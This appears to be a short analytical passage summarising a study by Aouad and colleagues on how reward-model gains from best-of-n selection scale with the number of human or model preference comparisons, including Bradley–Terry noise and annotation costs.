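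Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can still achieve a gain proportional to √(min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when answers have Bradley–Terry noise, although the constant depends on the amount of noise. Their construction compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses and ranks the responses by their share of wins.

They leave adaptive selection as an open question. But the upper bound depends on how many responses the comparisons involve, not on how the learner chose them, so it appears to extend to adaptive selection. If so, for large M, adaptive selection could raise the gain by at most a factor of about √2 over their construction, though it could still save many comparisons. With error-free answers, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,000 responses in 999 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500.

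Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then measured the largest gain from picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.

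In a repeat of the experiment, Bradley–Terry noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The √(log M) curve then explained 95.1% of the variation, and one based on log M explained 95.4%, so the data don't distinguish these two forms. Both are much flatter than √M. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so the curves partly measure the benefit of more varied prompts.

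If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 11%, and doubling them from 150,000 to 300,000 raises it by 3%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the percentages for a real model would differ. At this scale, a selection method that needs half as many comparisons could halve the annotation bill, but spending the savings on more comparisons would barely improve the language model.
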